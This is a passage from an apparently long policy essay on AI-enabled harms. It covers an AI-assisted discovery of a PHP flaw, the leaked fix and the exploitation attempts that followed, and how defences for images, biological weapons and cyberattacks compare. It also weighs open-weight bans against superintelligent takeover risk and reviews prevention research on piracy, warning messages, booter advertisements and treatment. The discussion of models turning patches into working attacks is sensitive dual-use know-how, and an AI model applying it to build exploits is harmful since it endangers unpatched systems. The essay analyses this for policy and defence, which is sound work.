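People noticed the memory flaw without AI. In 2024 the maintainers had several possible fixes, but each might break other software or open a new way to crash servers. They made decisions by consensus and knew of no way to exploit the flaw, so they kept putting off the repair. The PHP Foundation calls the delay "a structural failure". The maintainers agreed to fix the flaw after Calif produced a working attack. The repair still took ten weeks, and Pearlman (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, reports that it changed about 200 files and added more than 10,000 lines of code.

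OpenAI presented the discovery as proof that AI can find such flaws before criminals do. According to *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026), Calif was more cautious and thought its knowledge of PHP's history had mattered more than the model. Calif used only generally available models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker with the same knowledge could have tried the same thing, though OpenAI's safeguards might have blocked some of it.

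### The leak and what followed

Attackers can also use a published fix to find the flaw. Lee's browser experiment with GLM-5.3 shows how cheaply a model can turn that information into an attack. The maintainers therefore sent the PHP fix to large hosting companies and distributors early and asked them to keep it secret until the release.

Chainguard, one of the recipients, released the fix early. The PHP Foundation complains that this let any attacker study the fix while most users were still waiting for it. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said that reports of attacks justified the early release. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, argues that those reports don't withstand scrutiny. But Amazon's observation suggests that a few attackers already knew something about the flaws. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over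 yet*, thinks they had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves.

*PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the internet company Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts to exploit PHP2Shell in the ten hours before the announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours after it, and millions by the next day. German, Dutch and Japanese officials had not seen any succeed.

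The number of attempts is a poor measure of danger, because most of them could not have worked. CrowdSec, which sells a firewall, recorded 1,187 internet addresses that tried to use the flaws in the first five days. Known methods need several requests to the same server, but half of these addresses sent only one request, and just 24 sent ten or more to the same sensor. The public attack programs also didn't work reliably on a standard installation.

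Better programs existed in private. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that the security company Trail of Bits had one that its chief executive said worked on ordinary servers. By October 26, attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy server 35 times, which he had deliberately made easy, but no break-in at a real organization had been confirmed.

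It is hard to say how much the defenders' work contributed to this outcome. The flaws were difficult to exploit, the largest hosts had the fix early, and many organizations switched off their websites. Whittaker credits both the coordination and luck. In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. The precautions were certainly disruptive. Japanese banks and airlines took services offline, and the British government took down 32 of its own, according to Dowling (2026) in *PHP2Shell was exploited before the patch shipped*.

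The danger also continues wherever nobody installs the fix. Greig cites an analysis that found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them on versions too old to receive updates. Cisco's researchers estimated that about half of vulnerable systems might never get the fix. Two days after the release, someone disclosed another serious PHP flaw. Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* that the fix for that flaw was still on the way nearly four weeks later.

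### How much time the gap gives defenders

The PHP dates allow a rough estimate of how much time owners would have to install a fix. Calif's audit began 83 days before the fix was released. If defenders began such an audit on the day a new closed model came out, and an equally capable open-weight model followed four months later, owners would have about 39 days to install the fix. With a seven-month gap, they would have about 130 days.

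Those days are enough for a company with a maintenance team but not for an abandoned server. Whether the maker can update users' servers itself matters as much as the time. Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026) describes how the developers of WordPress, the website software, turned on forced automatic updates for affected versions when it had a critical flaw in July 2026. cPanel, whose software manages web servers, published a fix about 28 hours after confirming a flaw in April. PHP's maintainers can't push an update to every server, because many hosts and companies run their own copies. A developer who finds a fault in an open-weight model has the same problem.

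Better tools for finding flaws can also overwhelm the people who have to fix them. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that the OpenAI-funded programme, which later included Calif's audit, found hundreds of bugs in its first week but produced only 64 proposed code changes. The PHP team published 15 confirmed flaws between July 1 and October 21 and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* says engineers review findings before they reach maintainers, which should reduce that burden.

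Lack of money also limits defense. Whittaker notes that bug reports to PHP are rising while the number of contributors stays about the same, and that large technology companies don't pay their share. The PHP Foundation has asked the companies that depend on the language to fund its security. OpenAI has committed $1 billion in subsidized access to its security tools for defenders with few resources. The subsidy helps defenders find flaws and write fixes, but it doesn't pay anyone to install those fixes on a small shop's server.

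### Where each defence is strong

The three kinds of harm differ in who can stop them and in how much AI helps that person.

| | Images | Biological weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | Platforms, but not private or encrypted sharing | DNA companies and other suppliers of physical material | Software makers and the owners of each computer |
| Who pays | Platforms, charities and victims | DNA companies, and customers through prices and delays | Maintainers, some of them volunteers, and every owner |
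| How a capable model helps the defender | It can sort uploads, but can't establish consent or make people forget an image | It can reveal gaps in screening, but companies still have to check customers | It can find flaws and help write fixes, but owners still have to install them |

Biology has the best bottleneck, because anyone who uses synthetic DNA needs a manufacturer or a machine to make it. It is also the easiest place to act, since a screening law would apply to a limited number of companies. In cybersecurity, a strong model helps defenders about as much as attackers, and defenders have the source code and a few months' head start. But defenders must fix every copy of the software, because an attacker needs only one unpatched copy. Images are the hardest case, because a better generator gives offenders more convincing pictures and has almost no benefit for the people depicted.

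### Preparing for harm or restricting models

These defences protect people from harm whatever its source, including foreign models, leaked models and people who use no AI. They do not restrict lawful users of open-weight models, and they still work after a developer has published dangerous weights, when restrictions on release no longer can.

Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* makes a related argument against fighting for a ban now. It predicts that criminals will hack with open-weight models and cause billions of dollars in damage, but that governments will react long before the internet collapses. It concludes that people worried about AI should save their political influence for dangers that give no warning, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. The post argues that even bioterrorism is likely to give warning, because most past attackers were incompetent and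 models will double the effect of an attack before they multiply it a thousandfold. On this view, the first small AI-assisted attack would provoke a ban.

He concedes that such attacks may be too rare to provide that warning. Suppose serious attempts occur at random, once every five years on average, and models need two years to go from doubling an attack's effect to multiplying it a thousandfold. The chance of no attempt in those two years is e<sup>−2/5</sup>, or about 67%, so the warning would usually come too late. He thinks it more likely that AI will make attempts more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking alone will alarm governments in time. If attempts became five times as frequent, the chance of no warning would fall to about 14%.

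A stronger objection to waiting is that a ban after the first attack would not reach saved copies. If the model used in a small attack could also help with a much larger one, it would be too late to withhold it. Damage from hacking is easier to undo, since owners can restore a damaged system and fix the flaw. But a contagious virus spreads beyond anyone's control, and a victim can't take back an image that people have already seen.

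Preparation and restriction also depend on each other. Filtering dangerous knowledge from training data matters more where screening is weak, and delaying a release helps defenders only if they use the time to prepare.

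## Legal alternatives, warnings and help for users

Reducing demand for unlicensed films or fake nudes works without a central site. People who no longer want such material stop using it, whether it came from a website, a friend or a program on a home computer. Reducing demand can therefore prevent harm by people whom neither a provider nor the police can see. Legal services, warnings and offers of help still have to reach those people, and the best opportunity is usually early, while they are still searching on services run by companies.

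### Legal music and video

By early 2015 the music streaming service Spotify had 60 million users. A quarter paid for a subscription, and the rest listened for free with advertisements, so Spotify could compete with piracy on price as well as convenience.

Aguiar and Waldfogel (2015), in *Streaming Reaches Flood Stage*, compared Spotify use with unpaid downloads of music by 8,000 artists in 21 countries between April and December 2013, to see whether downloads fell most where and when Spotify grew fastest. Spotify published figures only for each country's 50 most popular songs, so they estimated its total use from those. They found that 47 extra streams replaced one unpaid download. The effect may be larger than it seems, because someone who downloads a song may play it dozens of times.

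The estimate assumes that Spotify's growth was unrelated to changes in demand for music. When Aguiar and Waldfogel compared individual artists instead, those with more streams also had more unpaid downloads, perhaps because popular artists attract both. The journal version, *As streaming reaches flood stage, does it stimulate or depress music sales?* (2018), also found that streaming displaced piracy, but it could not separate the effects of different streaming services.

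Free legal video did much less to change the habits of people who already used BitTorrent. In *The Effect of Subscription Video-on-Demand on Piracy* (Godinho de Matos, Ferreira and Smith, 2017), a telecommunications company gave ten premium film and television channels for 45 days to randomly chosen households that had used BitTorrent before. These households watched 4.6% more television and downloaded 4.2% less data, but overall they were no less likely than other households to use BitTorrent. But those whose tastes matched the channels were 18% less likely to use it. The researchers estimated that the households would pay at most $3.25 a month for a catalogue as large as Netflix's in the United States.

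The researchers concluded that film companies would also have to make piracy more troublesome or risky. Their study, like the site-blocking studies, comes from a research centre that the film studios' trade body helps fund. The experiment also left out people who had never used BitTorrent, so it can't show how many people never learn to use it because they have a good legal service.

In the European Union, piracy of television, music and films fell by 20% in 2018, 6% in 2019 and 34% in 2020, according to Wolters Kluwer's *EUIPO publishes report on Online Copyright Infringement in the European Union*. The total fall was about half. *Trends in Digital Copyright Infringement in the European Union* (2024) reports that piracy then grew until the end of 2021 and levelled off. In 2020 the average internet user accessed unlicensed television, music and films 5.9 times a month. In 2023 the average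 for the same three categories was 6.6, according to Bornas (2026) in *Online Copyright Infringement in the European Union*. With publications and software included, the average was 10.2 in 2023 and 9.2 in 2024.

Europol blames piracy partly on the spread of films and series across competing legal services, according to TorrentFreak's *Europol Predicts Drop in Online Piracy*. The 2023 figures fit this explanation but don't prove it. They show 5.1 accesses a month for television and only 0.6 for music, where one subscription covers most popular songs. TorrentFreak's *EU Research Links Youth Unemployment and Income Inequality to More Piracy* suggests that money matters too, and notes that the figures are estimated visits to pirate sites, not a measure of what people watched.

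### Warnings on a decoy website

Researchers can't ethically offer people abuse imagery to see whether a warning stops them, so they have used legal stand-ins. In *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images* (2022), Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues set up a men's fitness website and advertised it to young Australian men. The website carried an ad for a fake site that promised free pornography to anyone who uploaded a sexual picture of a woman.

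Over seven months, 528 people clicked on the advertisement. A program randomly sent some of them straight to the fake site's entry page and showed the others a warning first. The warning said that sharing sexual images of people who look under 18 is a crime. One version added a short animation in which police arrest a man who has uploaded an image.

The same research group had earlier run an experiment with an advertisement for "barely legal" pornography, which features adults who look very young. *Effects of automated messages on internet users* (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues) describes the experiment, which had 419 participants in five groups. The table shows results for the group that received no warning and for two groups that received warnings about the police or the law.

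| Experiment | Message | People | Tried to enter the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Barely legal" pornography | None | 100 | 73% |
| "Barely legal" pornography | Police monitoring or criminal law | 180 | 50% |
| Upload a picture | None | 102 | 60% |
| Upload a picture | Text warning | 177 | 43% |
| Upload a picture | Text and animation | 249 | 38% |

The participants didn't know anyone was studying them, so they probably behaved naturally. But in the upload experiment, those who saw a warning also had to click through an extra page, and some may have left because of the delay. Showing the unwarned group a neutral extra page would have revealed how much the message itself mattered.

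The group sizes are also odd, because if each person had been equally likely to join each group, each would have had about 176 people, and a group as small as 102 would almost never occur. Either the chances were unequal, which wouldn't bias the result, or removing repeat visitors and automated programs affected the groups differently, which could distort it. The experiment also can't show whether people who turned back looked for similar material elsewhere.

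### The warning on Pornhub

A larger test took place on Pornhub, a major pornography site. From February 2021, British users who searched for terms associated with abuse imagery saw a warning that such material is illegal. The Internet Watch Foundation's *reThink chatbot evaluation* says the list of search terms has more than 28,000 entries in several languages. In March 2022, Pornhub added a simple chatbot that referred people to Stop It Now, an anonymous support service run by a British charity, the Lucy Faithfull Foundation.

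Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues (2024), in *reThink Chatbot Evaluation*, found that searches for these terms fell from about 0.101% of British searches in July 2021, when there was only a warning, to 0.080% in July 2022, when there was also a chatbot. In July 2023, when the chatbot was off for most of the month, the share was 0.088%. This suggests the chatbot helped, although Pornhub had also changed the warning's wording twice shortly before.

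The effect of the warning itself is harder to judge because the researchers had no data from before it appeared. About 82% of the sessions that triggered a warning triggered only one. Scanlan and colleagues take this as a sign that people stopped, but some may have continued on another site or device. Many people whose first action was a forbidden search stayed on Pornhub and watched its legal videos, so legal pornography may have been a substitute for some of them.

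Few people asked for help. The chatbot appeared about 2.8 million times and received 1,656 requests for information, about one for every 1,700 appearances. It led to 490 visits to the Stop It Now website. The charity identified 46 people who had probably contacted its helpline because of the chatbot or warning. Some wanted to change their behaviour, some feared arrest, and others only wanted to know how to remove the warning.

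Better design might have helped more of them. In a sample of typed conversations, the chatbot handled about half badly, though most users pressed buttons instead of typing. Its busiest time was 10 p.m., an hour after the helpline's latest closing time. Interest declined after the first three months, perhaps because the same people kept seeing the same message.

### Police advertisements about paid attacks

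Booters are sites like vDOS that knock websites or home connections offline for a fee. Many of their customers are young gamers who want to disconnect an opponent. From late December 2017 to June 2018, the UK's National Crime Agency (NCA) bought Google ads warning young people in Britain who searched for booters that such attacks are illegal.

Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Booting the Booters*, compared attacks on British and American targets, assuming that attackers often choose targets in their own country. Attacks grew in both countries during 2017. While the advertisements ran, growth stopped in Britain and accelerated in the United States. Attacks on British targets stayed level until August, then jumped and began to grow again.

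The advertisements were not the only possible cause. A British court sentenced a teenager for offences linked to vDOS on December 19, 2017, just as the campaign began, and police closed a large booter the following April. But attacks in Britain dropped for only about three weeks after the sentencing, so it probably doesn't explain the whole change. Collier and colleagues think the advertisements mainly kept new customers away by correcting a common belief that the attacks were more or less legal.

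*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of the campaign at only a few thousand pounds. It also reports that the effect disappeared soon after the advertisements stopped, and that similar campaigns elsewhere in Europe had mixed short-term results. New teenagers discover booters every year, so police would have to keep repeating the message. The National Crime Agency launched another Google campaign in December 2024, when police seized 27 booter sites.

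### Treatment and helplines

People who worry about their sexual interest in children may avoid seeking help if they expect a therapist to report them. Stop It Now therefore lets them stay anonymous. It handled an average of about 920 calls, emails and online chats a month in the period Scanlan and colleagues studied. In Germany, the Dunkelfeld prevention project at Berlin's Charité hospital has offered confidential treatment since 2005, including to people who have committed offences unknown to the police.

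The evidence that treatment reduces offending is limited. A 2015 pilot study of the Dunkelfeld project compared 53 treated men with 22 on a waiting list. The treated men improved on several psychological risk factors, but 29 of the 32 who had used abuse imagery before kept using it during treatment. Andreas Mokros and Rainer Banse reanalysed the results in 2019 and found no statistically significant benefit.

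Two randomized trials in Sweden were more encouraging. In one, published in 2020, 52 men who had sought help received an injection of either a testosterone-lowering drug or a placebo. Two weeks later, a combined score for the risk of committing abuse had fallen more in the drug group. The trial was too small and short to show whether the drug prevented any abuse.

The other trial, published in 2022, recruited 160 users of abuse imagery, mostly through darknet forums. They received eight weeks of online cognitive behavioural therapy or a placebo programme. Those in therapy reported a larger drop in the time they spent viewing such material. The results relied on anonymous self-reports, but the trial showed that therapists can reach active offenders without identifying them. The same kind of therapy could reach people who generate images privately, if they want to stop.

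### Malcolm's argument for prevention

Jeremy Malcolm, an internet policy specialist, argues in CircleID's *How the War Against Child Abuse Material Was Lost* that governments, charities and technology companies have neglected prevention in favour of censorship and punishment. He says complete censorship would require surveillance of encrypted messages, which people could still avoid by using free encryption software. He also argues that American sentences are already so long that raising them deters nobody, and that offending has grown as sentences have lengthened.

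Malcolm compares this with the music industry, which he says failed to defeat piracy through the courts and then largely solved the problem with affordable, legal music services. He wants more education and more peer and professional support. He would also allow some people "victimless outlets" such as fiction, art and sex dolls, and he calls for research on whether these divert people from harming children.

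The comparison with music is limited because Spotify offers the same songs with their owners' permission, but nobody can license images of child abuse. Removing those images also helps the children in them, even if it doesn't reduce demand. Legal services didn't end piracy either, as the European figures show, and courts and site blocks helped push some people toward paying. Offending may have risen alongside penalties because the internet made the images easier to find.

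His case for education and treatment is much stronger than his case for substitutes. AI image generators have made the question of substitutes more urgent. Generated images might satisfy some people's interest and strengthen that of others, and the American judges in the Anderegg case found the research inconclusive. The images also have real victims if the generator was trained on images of real abuse.

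### Whether supervised AI services keep people off local models

There is little direct evidence on how many people would use local models if hosted services were worse. Godinho de Matos and colleagues describe the choice between legal video and piracy in terms that also suit AI. A legal service has a subscription fee *A* and an average loss *m* each time its catalogue lacks what the viewer most wants. Piracy takes a one-off effort *F* to learn and has drawbacks *c* per film, such as poor quality or legal risk. Someone who watches *L* films will prefer piracy if *F* + *cL* is less than *A* + *mL*.

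For a local model, *F* is the cost of a suitable computer and the effort of setting it up, and *c* is the disadvantage of slower or weaker answers. On a hosted service, *m* includes unwanted refusals and the loss of privacy. A $2,500 graphics card costs as much as ten years of a $20 monthly subscription, so an occasional user has little financial reason to switch. The calculation is different for a gamer who already owns the card, or for a company that sends millions of requests.

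Open-weight models are often cheaper to use than closed ones, but people can get that lower price from a cloud company without running the model themselves. Privacy is a better reason to run one locally, especially for hospitals and lawyers.

Excessive refusals probably drive some people away, especially novelists, security researchers and others with a legitimate need for what the service refuses. Once they have set up a local model, *F* no longer affects their choice, and only the cost of each further use matters. The BitTorrent experiment suggests that such people are hard to win back, even with a free service. Providers therefore have good reason to fix mistaken refusals early, for instance by giving identified professionals wider access.

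The risk that people will leave is not enough reason for providers to grant harmful requests. Some people who are refused will give up, and the rest will need a suitable computer or another service. A provider could study whether refusals lead people to install local models by refusing a randomly chosen group of professionals less often than a comparison group, then later asking how many in each group had installed one.

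### Harms without a legal substitute

A supervised service can offer legal versions of some things that people seek from unrestricted models, such as erotic fiction about adults or a test network where a curious teenager can practise hacking. But someone who wants a fake nude of a classmate who hasn't consented may not be interested in a picture of an invented adult, and fraudsters want other people's money. For these harms, only warnings, help or fear of getting caught can reduce demand.

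Warnings are most promising for people who don't realize their plans are illegal or harmful. Some teenagers probably see nudify apps as a joke, much as many booter customers thought their attacks were legal. A search engine could show them the law and a link to help when they look for such an app. That would reach many potential users, because nudify sites get much of their traffic from search results. App stores could do the same for their own searches, although they should also remove the apps.

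Model repositories could show a warning when someone searches for a model of a real person or for terms linked to abuse imagery. A warning on every model that doesn't refuse requests would be less useful, because many people download these models for lawful purposes and would soon ignore it. Hosted chatbots could offer a helpline number when they refuse a request that suggests sexual interest in children.

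Someone who already has a model and knows how to use it may never see any of these messages. Warnings built into the programs that run models would be as easy to avoid as filters.
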